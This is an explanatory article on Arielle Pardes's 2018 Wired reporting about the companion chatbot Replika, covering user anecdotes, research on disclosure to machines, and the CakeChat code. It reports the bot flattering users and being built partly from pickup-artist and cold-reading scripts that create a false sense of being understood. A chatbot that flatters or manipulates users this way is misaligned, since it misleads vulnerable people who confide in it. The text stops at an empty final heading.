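# Arielle Pardes's 2018 Wired Reporting on Replika and Emotional Chatbots

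## What Pardes reported, and what Replika was in 2018

The American technology magazine Wired published Arielle Pardes's article "The Emotional Chatbots Are Here to Probe Our Feelings" on 31 January 2018. The article is about software that people talk to about their feelings, and its main example is Replika, a phone app from the San Francisco startup Luka. Replika is a companion chatbot, a program for ongoing personal conversation rather than for completing tasks. In 2018 it was called an "emotional chatbot", a program designed to express emotion, respond to it, or both. Pardes reported that Luka was about to release Replika code under an open source licence, which lets outside developers take the code and build on it.

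Pardes joined Wired from Vice Media about a year before the article appeared. She covered Silicon Valley's culture more than its engineering. She spent five and a half years there, as a senior associate editor and then as a senior writer, according to *Wired senior writer Pardes set to depart* (Ahmed, 2022). She later led coverage of the Valley's people and culture at The Information, a technology news site, which she left in May 2023, according to *Pardes departs The Information for a new opportunity* (Roush, 2023).

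*Emobots* (Fong, 2018) described Replika alongside two other chatbots in use in early 2018, Woebot and XiaoIce. A former Stanford psychologist created Woebot to deliver small doses of cognitive behavioural therapy, and XiaoIce was a Microsoft chatbot with a huge following in China. Fong distinguished Woebot's therapeutic purpose from Replika's, which was only to be the user's friend. All these programs descend from ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the 1960s to imitate a therapist by turning a person's statements into open-ended questions. Weizenbaum was appalled that people told ELIZA private things even when they had watched him write the program.

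### From memorial bot to confidant

Replika grew out of the death of Eugenia Kuyda's close friend Roman Mazurenko, whom a hit-and-run driver killed in Moscow in late 2015. Kuyda, a former lifestyle reporter in Moscow, had already co-founded Luka to make a chatbot that recommended restaurants and handled similar errands. According to Quartz (2017), after Mazurenko's death she reread the thousands of messages they had exchanged, then fed them into a neural network, a system that finds statistical patterns in data, to make a bot that answered in his manner. *Replika-Effect* (Pediconi, Brunori and colleagues, 2025), a study of users' app reviews, dates the first version to three months after his death and its public release to May 2016. A story by Casey Newton in The Verge brought it wider attention that October. In the passage that Longreads' *Speak, Memory* (2016) reprints, Mazurenko's mother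 told Newton that she was getting to know her son better through the bot, which gave her "the illusion that he's here now".

Strangers began asking Luka for bots modeled on people they had lost or on themselves. Luka built Replika to let users make copies of themselves, and released it on Apple's app store on 13 March 2017. Unlike the Mazurenko bot, which started with old messages, a new Replika started blank and learned by asking its user questions. The user could also connect Instagram and Twitter accounts to it. Other people could then talk to the bot. The Quartz reporter who tested it found that his bot presented the same version of him to everyone, whether a colleague or an old friend. Luka hoped such bots would one day schedule appointments and handle other chores for their users.

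Kuyda said in Futurism's *Your New Best Friend*, an article from early 2018, that during testing users cared less about making digital versions of themselves than about confiding in the bot. Her engineers therefore concentrated on software that could listen well and ask good questions. The change was gradual, since the 2017 version already had a private daily session in which the bot asked how the user's day had gone and had them rate their mood from 1 to 10. But in 2017 owners could also show their Replika to other people, whereas by early 2018, Futurism reported, each Replika talked only to its owner.

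Luka opened the app to the general public on 1 November 2017, after months of invitation-only access. Fong dates the start of the invitation period to 2016, possibly because Luka had a few hundred test users before the March 2017 release. The app Pardes wrote about was free, and Luka required parental supervision for teenagers under 18. A user tapped an icon of a hatching egg, gave the bot a name and, if they liked, a gender, and picked up the conversation where it had stopped.

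### The article

This account of Pardes's article relies on other people's published descriptions and quotations of it. The fullest source is They Say / I Blog's *Bots that care*, a page of discussion questions for students using a writing textbook, with reader comments.

Pardes explained emotional chatbots by comparing them with the assistants already on people's phones. Siri, she wrote, is "like your co-workers, all business", whereas a personal chatbot can offer "something like friendship". One commenter quotes her description of a companion with whom to "celebrate victories, lament failures, and trade weird internet memes". Another says she expected such bots to be useful because people open up more readily to a machine than to a human. This last point is known only from a student's paraphrase, so it is a safer guide to her general argument than to her wording.

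She quoted several experts on AI, though the blog names none of them. She also described the experience of at least one user, Kaitelyn Roepke, whose Replika had asked whether she had tried praying. Affectiva, a company that makes emotion-recognition software, was pleased to report that Pardes had looked beyond Replika, mentioning the company and citing an opinion piece by Rana el Kaliouby, "We Need Computers With Empathy". According to Affectiva, she briefly named cars as an area with potential for emotion-sensing software but did not examine any single use at length. The company had a commercial reason to advertise the coverage, so its notice is most useful for confirming the occasion of the article and the breadth of its subject.

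Pardes mentioned a possible debate over whether chatbots "should become placeholders for emotional relationships with real humans". But her ending leaned towards the people building them. The argument there was that many of us may not feel very connected to others, and that this leaves "a huge space for products to do more like that". The phrase sounds like speech and may belong to someone she interviewed, but she still ended with the case for more such products. The textbook's editors took the whole piece as advocacy and asked students whether its argument persuaded them. Such questions need a thesis for students to challenge, so the editors may have read a firmer one into the piece than Pardes intended.

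Early accounts of the article were imprecise about what Luka was giving away. Affectiva wrote of "Replika's underlying code", as if the whole app were being released. Kuyda told Fong a few weeks later that the released software, CakeChat, was the part of Replika responsible for empathy and for generating different emotions. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018), a technical paper from that December, still states without qualification that Replika "has been open-sourced".

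### Intimacy, dependence and personal data

The worries that people now most often connect with early reporting on Replika are intimacy, emotional dependence and data collection. There is good evidence that Pardes raised intimacy in January 2018, but little evidence that she raised the other two. Her line about "placeholders" is plainly about intimacy, although she posed it as a question for others to debate and did not answer it in any passage that others quote.

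Emotional dependence has a narrower meaning, which is reliance on a chatbot that continues despite harm or causes distress when access changes. None of the descriptions of the article mentions it. Readers may have made the association because of an essay The Conversation published within weeks, *Do we want to live in a world where our best friends are AI chatbots?* The essay cited Wired for the open source release, but its arguments were different. It argued that an app that learns from its user lets people "hear only what you want to hear", which encourages narcissism and leaves them worse at dealing with others. It also discussed addiction to phones and social media. The World Economic Forum republished the essay as *Your new best friend could be artificial* (2018), and anyone who learned of the Wired article through the essay could easily attribute its warnings to Pardes. The complaint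 about flattery recurred five years later, when a writer for UnHerd (2023) tried a Replika and found it "endlessly emollient".

Reporters could have asked about dependence in early 2018. Futurism asked Astrid Weiss, who studies human-robot interaction at TU Wien in Vienna. Weiss said there were no studies of long-term relationships between people and AI, because such relationships had hardly existed until then. She thought spending too much time on a machine that gives little back could lead to depression and loneliness. This was informed speculation, about the best any journalist could have obtained at the time.

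Pardes came closer to the subject in another Wired article, about robotic companions. According to a short MIT News notice, she spoke with Kate Darling, who studies the ethics of robotics at MIT, about the popularity of these machines and concerns that people were becoming emotionally attached to them. Darling's view, in Pardes's words, was that "it's human nature to feel those bonds with machines that mimic emotion". The notice gives no publication date, and Pardes worked at Wired from early 2017 to August 2022, so the article could have come before or after her piece on Replika. Attachment also differs from dependence, since people are attached to many things that do them no harm, and Darling's remark, if anything, treats the bond as normal.

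Wired had also published an earlier article by Pardes about chatbots, "What My Personal Chat Bot Is Teaching Me About AI's Future," in November 2017, the month Replika launched publicly.

In a comment on They Say / I Blog, Nathan Mehta shared Pardes's excitement about the technology but objected that "she fails to address the security risk". Mehta reasoned that a bot people treat as a companion would hold a great deal of personal information, which someone could sell. Mehta faulted only the article, allowing that the developers might be addressing the problem. One comment is weak evidence that the article left out privacy, but Mehta had read it closely enough to quote it, and no other account describes a passage on the subject. The objection was sound, and later findings about Replika's handling of data supported it.

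### What later readers took from it

The article was used in teaching, and readers drew different conclusions from it. One commenter on They Say / I Blog found Pardes persuasive, saying that people do confide more easily in machines. Another thought nobody should develop such a bot because it would make everyone the centre of their own world. A third proposed Replika as a way to reduce suicides, citing the Roepke anecdote. That went well beyond Kuyda's own claims at the time; she insisted to Futurism that Replika was meant to be a friend, not a therapist.

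Researchers and other journalists mostly cited Pardes's report for its download figure. The Conversation cited it for two million downloads since November, and Pediconi and colleagues cited Pardes for the same figure in 2025. Whitehead (2020), in *Not quite human*, also gave more than two million downloads "since its launch in November". Whitehead's page is dated February 2020, but the wording fits early 2018, so a reader who trusts the date will place the launch two years too late.

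The figure sits awkwardly beside others from the same period:

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, after the March release | over 100,000 | downloads | Quartz |
| 1 November 2017 | 1.5 million | people on the waiting list | Futurism |
| 31 January 2018 | 2 million | downloads since November | Wired, as cited by The Conversation |
| Early 2018 | over 500,000 | people signed up to chat | Futurism |
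| March 2018 | a few thousand a day | new users | Fong |

Two million downloads between 1 November and 31 January is about 22,000 a day, several times the rate that Fong reported in March. Both figures can be right if most of the waiting list arrived in the first weeks. The gap between two million downloads and half a million sign-ups is harder to explain, but many people install an app and never create an account. Quartz got its number from Luka's co-founder Philip Dudchuk, and the other figures probably came from the company as well. The two million is best taken as a measure of curiosity. It does not measure how many people talked to a Replika regularly, and later writers overstated it by turning "downloads" into "users".

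Replika's later user totals are also inconsistent. Pediconi and colleagues report 7 million users for 2019, but they also cite a June 2023 email in which the company gave the number as more than 4 million. According to Dear's *Cuddling up to the computer*, the company now reports more than 40 million.

A second statistic attributed to Pardes is much less reliable. A popular online encyclopedia cites her article for the claim that roughly 25% of Replika's users pay an annual subscription. Both Futurism and Fong described the app as free in early 2018. Users may have been able to pay extra for certain chats, as New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams* mentions in its account of the 2017 launch, but that isn't an annual subscription. The clearest report of an annual price is in Input's *Chatbots and the loneliness epidemic*, which says a March 2020 update put romantic personalities and roleplay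 behind a paywall starting at about $50 a year. The 25% figure also seems too high for 2018, since a quarter of two million users is 500,000 subscribers, roughly as many people as Futurism counted on the entire service. Most likely the figure belongs to a later period and somebody attached it to the wrong footnote.

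## What users told reporters about confiding in the bot

Reporters in early 2018 had no long-term studies to draw on, so they relied on users' own stories. These are most safely read as case reports, which is what doctors call write-ups of a single patient. A case report can establish that something happens and describe it in detail, but without a comparison group it can't show how common it is or what caused it.

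### One anecdote in two versions

Kaitelyn Roepke's story appeared in both Wired and Futurism. Pardes wrote, in a passage that a commenter on They Say / I Blog quotes, that Roepke was venting to her Replika when it asked, "Have you tried praying?" Roepke, a devout Christian, wrote to Luka about how much the moment had meant to her.

Futurism interviewed Roepke, whom it calls Katt, at much greater length. She was 19 and worked in a bookshop café in Spokane, Washington. She was convinced a coworker had spoiled a customer's drink order to make her look bad, and she sent a long, angry message about it to her Replika, which she had named Jasper. Jasper asked whether she had tried praying for the coworker. She then did so, and said she stopped feeling angry afterward.

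In the longer account, Roepke had told Jasper a few weeks earlier that she prayed regularly, which makes the bot's question less mysterious. She still felt it was a "real self-aware moment", but a program could have produced the question by storing her remark and bringing it up later. It could also have been a stock line about prayer that happened to reach someone who prays. Neither account reproduces the conversation, so there is no way to tell. The accounts also word the question differently. "Have you tried praying?" is advice for calming down, whereas praying *for her* means wishing the coworker well, which is closer to what Roepke went on to do.

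Futurism also reported that Roepke talked to Jasper for almost two hours a day, about a quarter of her time on her phone. She told it things she kept from her parents, siblings, cousins and boyfriend, all of whom she lived with, because she feared that people close to her would judge her opinions. The short version of the story omits these details and presents only a touching coincidence. Whether it is worrying that she confided in Jasper depends on whether she would have confided in a person if she hadn't had the app, which an interview can't establish.

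### Other users, happy and unhappy

Leticia Stoc, a 23-year-old Dutch woman with autism, was doing an internship in New Zealand, where she knew nobody. She talked to her Replika most mornings and evenings, and told Futurism that its encouragement helped her prepare to meet new people. She also said a friend from home had noticed that she seemed more independent. This secondhand remark is the closest these stories come to an outside observation, and moving abroad could also have made her more independent.

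Cat Peterson, a 34-year-old mother of two in North Carolina, spent about an hour a day with her Replika. She said it had made her choose her words more carefully and think about how they made others feel. She also hoped it would help her break free of her insecurities, but that had not happened yet.

Benjamin Shearer, a 37-year-old single father in Florida, had a Replika that told him every day that it loved him. This mostly reminded him of what he was missing, and he told Futurism he was now looking for a real girlfriend.

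Brooke Lim, who had a terminal illness, described the worst experience. Her Replika asked where she saw herself in five years. When she answered such questions honestly, it replied with either links to a suicide hotline or answers that "sound glib". Luka had programmed the app to offer crisis contacts when a user typed certain suicidal phrases, and a truthful remark about dying soon would probably have triggered that response.

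Lim's complaint is stronger evidence than the happier stories. The fault was in the bot's replies, so one case is enough to show that the app could fail a dying user in this way. Stoc and Peterson credited the bot with changes in themselves, but those changes could have had other causes, so checking their claims would take a comparison group.

Two journalists who tried the app felt some of the same relief. The Quartz reporter began during a bad week, when he was sleeping poorly and rating his days at around 4 out of 10. His ratings later rose, which he credited to the daily questions because they made him realise that nothing especially bad had happened. But people who start something at a low point often feel better later whatever they do, so the app may not have caused the rise. In *This Phone Bot Learns From You To Help You Cope With Loneliness*, Hale valued having somewhere to take racing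 thoughts at 3 a.m. without burdening friends, even though the bot still couldn't hold a fluent conversation.

### Why people may tell a machine more

Several of these users said they confided in a bot because it wouldn't judge them. Futurism and Quartz both supported this explanation by citing research on Ellie, an animated female interviewer that a University of Southern California team built with US military funding. Ellie asks questions aloud to help doctors detect depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The program nods, smiles and says things like "I'm sorry to hear that".

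*It's Only a Computer* (2014), by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, describes the main experiment. The researchers recruited 239 adults through the classified advertising site Craigslist. They accepted anyone between 18 and 65 with adequate eyesight, though Futurism called the participants soldiers. Each participant was alone in the room while talking to Ellie. The experimenters told some participants, chosen at random, that a computer was running the conversation. They told the rest that Ellie was like a puppet controlled by a colleague next door, who could see and hear them. Separately, they varied whether a person or a computer was really in control.

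After the interview, participants filled in questionnaires about how much they had feared the interviewer would judge them badly and how much they tended to present themselves flatteringly. Those who believed they were talking to a computer scored lower on both, at 16.5 against 18.6 for fear and 56.3 against 59.8 for flattering self-presentation. The scores varied with whether participants believed a person was listening, but not with who was actually in control. In the university's own account, *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests*, Abrams (2014) adds that people who thought they were alone with a computer also showed more intense sadness on their faces. Video of the interviews recorded this behavior, whereas the questionnaires measured only how willing people felt to disclose.

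The effect on fear was modest. Gratch and colleagues give its size as 0.75 standard deviations, but their averages and test statistic imply about 0.4. They also excluded 85 of the 239 recruits from the analysis, most for misidentifying who was controlling Ellie. Excluding people for what they believed weakens the random assignment, since those who accept one story may differ from those who accept the other.

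A later paper, *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017), did study service members. It analysed answers from 24 National Guard members who had just returned from Afghanistan. Asked about three core symptoms of PTSD, the Guard members reported an average of 0.25 on the official health form, which goes on their military record, 0.33 on an anonymous version and 0.79 to the virtual interviewer. But the interviewer's questions were more open-ended, so in a second study of 126 current and former service members, the researchers used the same wording for the interviewer and the anonymous form. Participants reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the interviewer and 1.05 on the form, a smaller gap that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The difference was clear only among people with milder symptoms. Everyone had also completed the anonymous form first, and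 being asked a second time may have prompted some to say more.

None of these studies compared Ellie with an in-person human interviewer. They show that people feel safer when they believe nobody is watching, though they are often taken to show that people open up more to machines than to humans. Direct comparisons are less favourable to machines. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* cites its authors' earlier finding that people shared more with a human than with a humanoid robot, although in another experiment disclosure to a robot grew over ten sessions. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* cites a study in which people rated their disclosures to a chatbot and to a human as equally intimate, but feared less judgment from the chatbot and trusted the human more. Lower trust could matter most in medicine, where,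 according to *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, it may cancel out the advantage of not feeling judged.

The findings on Ellie also apply imperfectly to Replika because participants talked to Ellie once, in a laboratory, while Replika's users came back for months. Gratch and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that the benefit may fade with repeated use. In that work, people became more concerned over time with looking good to an on-screen character, but less so with a text-based system. Replika was a text app in early 2018, so the benefit might fade less for its users if that result holds.

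### The warnings, and Kuyda's reply

The researchers and writers Futurism consulted worried about the same features that users liked. Astrid Weiss's concern about how little a chatbot gives back went beyond loneliness. She thought users might come to expect too much of their bots, and might also start to expect other people to be like a companion that never judges and that they can switch off at will.

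Thomas Arnold, of the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University, suspected that people might want chatbots because the bots require no intimacy in return and pose no challenges. The Quartz reporter, who used Replika himself, wrote, "I'm my Replika's favorite topic," and compared the bot to a best friend who makes no demands.

A later paper, *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, complicates Weiss's point about reciprocity. Participants in its experiment felt closer to partners whose replies disclosed more about themselves, and the AI's replies disclosed more than the humans' did, so a program can imitate giving something back. But participants felt closer to the AI than to humans only when the researchers labelled the AI as human, which suggests that people also care whether they are talking to a person.

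Richard Yonck, who had written a book about the future of human-AI interaction, warned that a bot that copies its user's speech and thinking too closely could deepen habits of mind such as anger, isolation or even xenophobia. The users' stories give only weak support for this. Hale's bot copied the writer's emojis and missing full stops, which is a matter of style. Roepke's bot may have reflected her own habit of prayer back to her, but prayer calmed her down. If the bot had reflected her suspicion of the coworker instead, it could have made her angrier. Yonck also doubted that any chatbot was sensitive enough to help someone in deep distress, and Lim's experience supports that doubt.

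Kuyda conceded to Fong that Replika "doesn't understand anything" and only creates a sense of understanding, but she asked whether people need more than that. She also saw no reason to object if robots can meet a need for empathy and friendship and then help people make more human friends. Her first point has some support. According to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, an influential theory of intimacy holds that people feel close to someone whose response makes them feel understood and cared for. A program might be able to make people feel understood.

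For the second part, Kuyda's example was the film *Her*, in which a man grows close to his computer's operating system, makes peace with his ex-wife and starts spending time with another person. The film is fiction, so it can only illustrate the idea. Stoc is the best real example in the press reports. Testing the claim would have required following users over time to see whether they gained or lost friends.

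In her other defence, Kuyda told Futurism that feeling connected is "first and foremost about feeling connected to yourself". This fits poorly with her argument about making friends, because a user who withdrew from other people but felt more at peace would count as a success by this standard, even though they had failed to gain more human friendship. Futurism concluded that chatbots were still too clumsy to pull people away from human relationships, but expected some users to become addicted or isolated as the technology improved.

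### How the stories reached reporters

Two publications told Roepke's story, though she was one of more than 500,000 people who had signed up. She had written to thank Luka, so the company very likely put reporters in touch with her. Customers who write to thank a company are not typical, and people who get bored and delete an app rarely write to its maker.

Luka passed on other stories without names. Kuyda told Quartz about comments on the company's Facebook page from people who said they had few friends or nobody who would listen. Her co-founder Philip Dudchuk described a user who had been considering suicide and had found talking to the bot a rare bright spot. Quartz went further and wrote that the bot had helped keep this person alive. In November 2017 Kuyda made a stronger claim to The Daily Beast for *You'll Never Be Alone Again With This One Weird Chatbot Trick*, citing anonymous feedback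 about someone who changed their mind about suicide after talking to a Replika. This may be the same person. Such messages could well be sincere, but a reporter who gets them from the company can't ask the user who wrote them what else was going on at the time.

Reporters also heard from users through Facebook. Lim had posted her complaint in a closed users' group, and Shearer wrote to Futurism through Facebook Messenger. Fong counted more than 30,700 members in one such group, Friends of Replika, about 6% of the sign-ups Futurism reported. Many of them were keen enough to give Luka feedback or write small pieces of code. Even among enthusiasts like these, Futurism found complaints about glitches and about different bots sending the same questions and memes. The complaints count for more because they came from people inclined to like the product, but a group like this is no basis for estimating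 how many users were satisfied.

Luka later used the press coverage in its advertising. A 2024 copy of Replika's App Store listing quotes Wired's line that "many Replika users have discovered something like friendship". It also quotes the Quartz reporter's remark that thinking about big questions can be therapeutic, but leaves out his warning in the same article that Replika could become "the ultimate filter bubble". The listing tells people going through depression, anxiety or "a rough patch" that they can always count on Replika.

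## What the makers said they were building, and what their code did

In 2018 Artem Rodichev, who led Luka's AI team, told the conference organiser RE•WORK that Replika's primary goal was to give users emotional support, cheer them up and encourage them. This fits Kuyda's insistence that Replika was a friend, not a therapist. She also told Futurism that social media keeps people connected only superficially, while Replika aimed to make them feel connected. By that modest standard, the app succeeds if people feel better after a chat, and a program can cheer someone up without any information about what is wrong.

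Woebot's makers wanted to treat a problem. Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to notice distorted negative thoughts and restate them more objectively or more kindly. Fong reported that Woebot taught this through short lessons, stories, videos and rewriting exercises. Users could type freely, but it also offered buttons that kept them on a planned path. Futurism reported that it tracked moods and ended conversations after ten minutes at most. Woebot needed little memory to do this. In March 2018 it still responded mainly to the user's last message, and its makers were still planning to have it look for patterns over a longer history.

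Affectiva, which Pardes mentioned, worked on detecting emotions. Its chief executive, Rana el Kaliouby, told the technology publisher O'Reilly in 2017 that devices should sense and adapt to emotions as humans do. The company mostly measured faces, and *How Affectiva’s Rana el Kaliouby Is Engineering Emotional Intelligence* (De La Cruz, 2017) put its database at 4.8 million faces from 75 countries. It also had a speech tool which, according to VentureBeat's *Affectiva CEO*, detected laughter, anger, volume and pauses but ignored the meaning of the words. Neither method would have helped much with typed messages, which were most of Replika's input.

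El Kaliouby argued that people were already confiding in machines. In AI Business' *Affectiva To Make Technology Emotionally Intelligent*, she described research in which people talked to a chatbot built into cars about ill health and abusive relationships. "If they're doing this anyhow, we'd better respond to it," she said. In the opinion piece that Pardes cited, she went further, writing that young people were losing some of their empathy because they grow up with interfaces that lack emotion, and that emotion-sensing machines might bring people closer together. She wanted people to opt in before anyone shared their data, and she warned about bias, but she was confident that the good would far outweigh the bad, and she was also selling the technology. The car example supports only part of her case, since being able to detect fear in a driver's voice doesn't enable a machine to work out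 how to help someone in an abusive relationship.

Expressing an emotion, detecting one and treating a problem are separate abilities. A greeting card can express affection without detecting anything, a camera can recognise a frightened face without doing anything about it, and a good self-help workbook can teach someone to handle anxiety without expressing or detecting emotion. The code that Luka gave away was for expressing emotions, but Rodichev wanted Replika to detect them too. He told RE•WORK that a chatbot that could read a user's mood could better understand what that person needed. He also admitted that sarcasm was hard to detect and that text alone doesn't always reveal how someone feels.

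### How CakeChat wrote a reply

Luka set up the public repository for CakeChat on 30 January 2018, the day before Wired published Pardes's article. CakeChat has two main parts, an encoder that turns the recent conversation into numbers and a decoder that turns those numbers into a reply.

The encoder processes each recent message word by word and produces a list of numbers that summarises it. It then combines these summaries, in order, into one list for the whole exchange. Luka's *CakeChat* (2018) calls this list the thought vector.

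The decoder writes the reply one word at a time. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, based on the thought vector, the words it has already written and an emotion label. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

P(reply | c, e) = P(w₁ | c, e) × P(w₂ | w₁, c, e) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, c, e)

Here c is the thought vector, e is the emotion label and w₁ to wₙ are the words of the reply. The label appears in every factor, so it can affect the choice of every word.

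A developer could have the program pick each word at random according to these probabilities, so the same message might get a different answer each time. Another setting, beam search, built several promising replies at once and chose the most probable. The program could also write several candidates and rank them with a second network trained in reverse, from reply to message. This favours replies that fit the particular message over ones that would fit almost any message. In Luka's *Replika Building an Emotional conversation with Deep Learning*, slides about the whole app, the engineers noted that this ranking made replies more varied but was slow, while beam search gave steadier and duller replies.

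Luka used a separate emotion classifier to label each message in a large Twitter collection as neutral, joy, anger, sadness or fear. CakeChat then learned which words tended to go with each label. Rodichev called this emotional conditioning, and wrote in a launch comment on Product Hunt's *CakeChat* page that it "allows switching emotions expressed in the response". Developers could also train the same network with topics or speakers' names as labels, and it would process them the same way as emotions.

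Descriptions of CakeChat often give figures from a later rewrite that used different software libraries. Luka's documentation for the rewrite has a 2019 copyright notice. The closest guide to the January 2018 release is an early version of the documentation, which Luka dated 2018.

| | Early version (2018) | Rewrite (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Software libraries | Theano and Lasagne | Keras and TensorFlow |
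| Emotion labels | 5 | 5 |
| Context | 3 turns | 3 turns |
| Longest message it could take in | 30 tokens | 30 tokens |
| Longest reply | 32 tokens | 32 tokens |
| Encoder and decoder, each | 2 layers of 512 units | 2 layers of 768 units |
| Training data | Twitter conversations, size not given | about 50 million Twitter dialogues |

A token is roughly a word or a punctuation mark. A layer's units are the numbers it carries from one word to the next, so 768 units give the network more room to summarise a message than 512. The number of connections from a layer back to itself grows with the square of its units, so the rewrite has 2.25 times as many.

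The figure of 50 million dialogues may well apply to both versions. Luka listed the same number in the slides, and Time.Graphics' *Birth of Replika* links to the original file in a company folder named "scai2017". The slides also list 1.4 million sign-ups, close to the size of the waiting list when the app opened to the public in November 2017. Luka therefore probably had the full collection before it released CakeChat, though the first public model may not have used all of it.

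Luka gives the size of the collection of fifty million dialogues as 11 gigabytes, or about 220 characters per dialogue, roughly the length of two or three short tweets. Rodichev told RE•WORK that a bot that talks like a good friend needs huge numbers of chats between friends, which only companies with popular messaging apps, such as Facebook, could easily get. CakeChat learned from public exchanges on Twitter instead.

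Luka last updated the code in May 2020 and later stopped maintaining it, advising developers to use dialogue models based on transformers, a newer kind of neural network, because they worked better.

### Who chooses the emotion

In an example from the documentation, a developer sends CakeChat three messages, "Hello", "Hi!" and "How are you?", along with the label "joy". The program returns "I'm fine!"

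The developer chose "joy" before CakeChat wrote anything. Nobody in the exchange had said they were happy, and CakeChat did not return a judgement about anyone's mood. If the developer had sent the same three messages with "sadness", the label would have steered CakeChat toward a sad reply. If the developer sends no label, CakeChat uses "neutral", even if the messages sound upset.

The example is a weak demonstration even of expression, because "I'm fine!" would also work as a neutral reply. The documentation doesn't show matching replies for the other four labels, so a reader can't see how much difference the label made. In a second, odder version, the messages are "hi!", "hi, how are you?" and "good!", and the program again returns "I'm fine!" The speakers alternate, so CakeChat is now replying as the person who asked the question, yet it answers that question. Luka introduced this only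 as what a response might look like, but it is a fair illustration of a program that has learned what usually appears near "how are you?" and doesn't keep track of who asked.

The user's feelings could affect CakeChat's replies indirectly, through the words the encoder takes in. A message about a death would probably get a different reply from a message about a new job, even with the same label. But that difference would come from how people on Twitter tend to answer such messages. The program never identifies the user's emotion or passes it on.

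Replika probably did try to detect emotions in what people typed. The slides list emotion classification and sentiment analysis among the app's components, and they describe its reply-writing model as taking the user's personality and emotional state into account. Luka seems not to have released the emotion classifier, because the CakeChat documentation refers developers who want to label their own data to outside tools such as DeepMoji. Luka also didn't publish the classifier's accuracy or explain how the app used the user's emotion to choose the emotion label for its reply. If the app copied the label, it would answer sadness with sadness and anger with anger. To comfort someone, it would need a rule about which emotion to answer with, and that rule would contain most of what people mean by empathy. Kuyda therefore gave CakeChat too much credit when she described it as the part responsible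 for empathy.

### What three turns can hold

The three turns are the user's latest message, the bot's message before it and the user's message before that. Each turn was limited to 30 tokens, so CakeChat generated its reply from at most 90 tokens.

This doesn't match how Kuyda described the technology to Fong. She said that software able to keep "all the previous conversation turns" in memory and base its answer on them would have seemed barely conceivable a few years earlier. The released code could not do this, but she may have been thinking of where the field was heading, or of a version inside the app with a longer window than the public one.

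The limit also affects how Roepke's story can be explained, though any explanation is inference because Luka never published a record of how the app produced the question about prayer. She used the app so heavily that, after a few weeks, her earlier remark about praying would have been far outside three turns, and outside a window many times longer. If the app did use the remark, a component other than CakeChat must have supplied it. Otherwise, the question was a stock line, or CakeChat's counterpart in the app happened to produce it from patterns in its training data. Her complaint about the coworker was also long, so a model with a 30-token limit would probably have processed only part of it.

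Replika could store such a remark. According to the slides, the app could recognise statements about the user and choose replies from collections that users had filled in themselves. *Being Friends With Yourself* (Nima, 2017) describes a two-week test that October in which a man and a woman each raised a Replika on a separate account. The app's My Days feature saved 128 moments from the man's chats and 78 from the woman's, and the man's bot could repeat some of his ideas to him. The app was therefore storing personal material and reusing some of it at about the time of Roepke's exchange, though the test doesn't show that it retrieved her remark about prayer, and storing a remark doesn't amount to understanding why someone prays.

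Kuyda described Replika to Fong as "a bunch of algorithms strung together", and Luka's own slides bear her out.

### Scripts, stored replies and crisis links

The slides describe an app organised around scenarios. A scenario is a map of a possible conversation, with points where the bot says or asks something and rules for what comes next. At each point the app could use several tools. One checked whether the user's message meant roughly the same as a given sentence, so a script could continue even if the user phrased an answer unexpectedly. Another wrote new replies in the way CakeChat does. A third searched collections of existing replies for one that suited the message.

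Luka trained this search tool to match messages with replies, but at first it tended to pick sentences that closely resembled what the user had just said. The engineers fixed this by including the user's own message among the wrong answers during training, so that the tool learned to avoid it. They reported that this and other difficult wrong answers together improved a standard measure of ranking quality by 40%. Luka was thus working against at least the most literal form of the worry that Replika would only reflect people back to themselves. But the engineers also judged the app by its users' likes and dislikes, and reported that 85% of ratings were likes, though users can like an agreeable reply as easily as a helpful one.

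It is uncertain how much of Replika's conversation was written in advance. In March 2018 Kuyda told Fong that about 50% of it was unscripted and ran on neural networks, and that this share would reach 90% that year. Five years later, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, she recalled an early product that was 90% scripts and retrieval from collections of replies, and 10% AI-generated. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. The search tool was a neural network, but many of the replies it chose from were written in advance, so the same reply could count as "neural networks" in 2018 and as "scripts and retrieval" in 2023. She may also have been thinking of 2017 in the later interview.

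In 2018 Kuyda was promoting a startup as technologically advanced, which gave her a reason to emphasize its neural networks. By 2023 she was explaining why Luka had restricted erotic roleplay, and it helped her case that the early app had generated so little of its own text. Users' complaints about repeated questions and memes are consistent with a heavily scripted app, and Futurism attributed the repetition partly to a limited stock of phrases. The 50% figure is best read as the share of conversation in which a neural network had some part. The share that a network composed was probably much smaller.

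The scripts came from several sources. Quartz reported that Luka worked with psychologists on questions that would get people to open up. According to Futurism, the company also consulted Will Kabat-Zinn, who teaches meditation and Buddhism, and used scripts from pickup artists' books on how to start a conversation and make a person feel good. The scripts also drew on cold reading, techniques magicians use to convince strangers that they know things about them. A cold reader makes remarks that suit many people and lets each listener supply the personal meaning.

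Users often reported that Replika seemed to know them, but Luka had included cold reading scripts, which can create that impression without any knowledge of the person. This weakens the reports as evidence of the bot's intelligence. Nobody has shown that the question about prayer came from such a script, but a user's feeling of being understood doesn't show that the app understood. The feeling could still comfort the user, which is all that Rodichev's stated goal required.

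Luka built set responses for the most serious conversations instead of relying on generated text. The app suggested relaxation exercises if a user seemed clearly low, and gave out crisis contacts in response to fixed phrases. Engineers can check in advance how the app will respond to a fixed phrase, which they couldn't do with a network that picks its words by probability. But fixed phrases also fail in predictable ways, because a person can be in danger without using any word on the list, and an honest remark can set off the response by mistake, as probably happened to Brooke Lim. According to the slides, a fifth of Replika's users were aged 13 to 19, so many of the people who depended on that list were teenagers.

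## What later studies and regulators found about dependence and data

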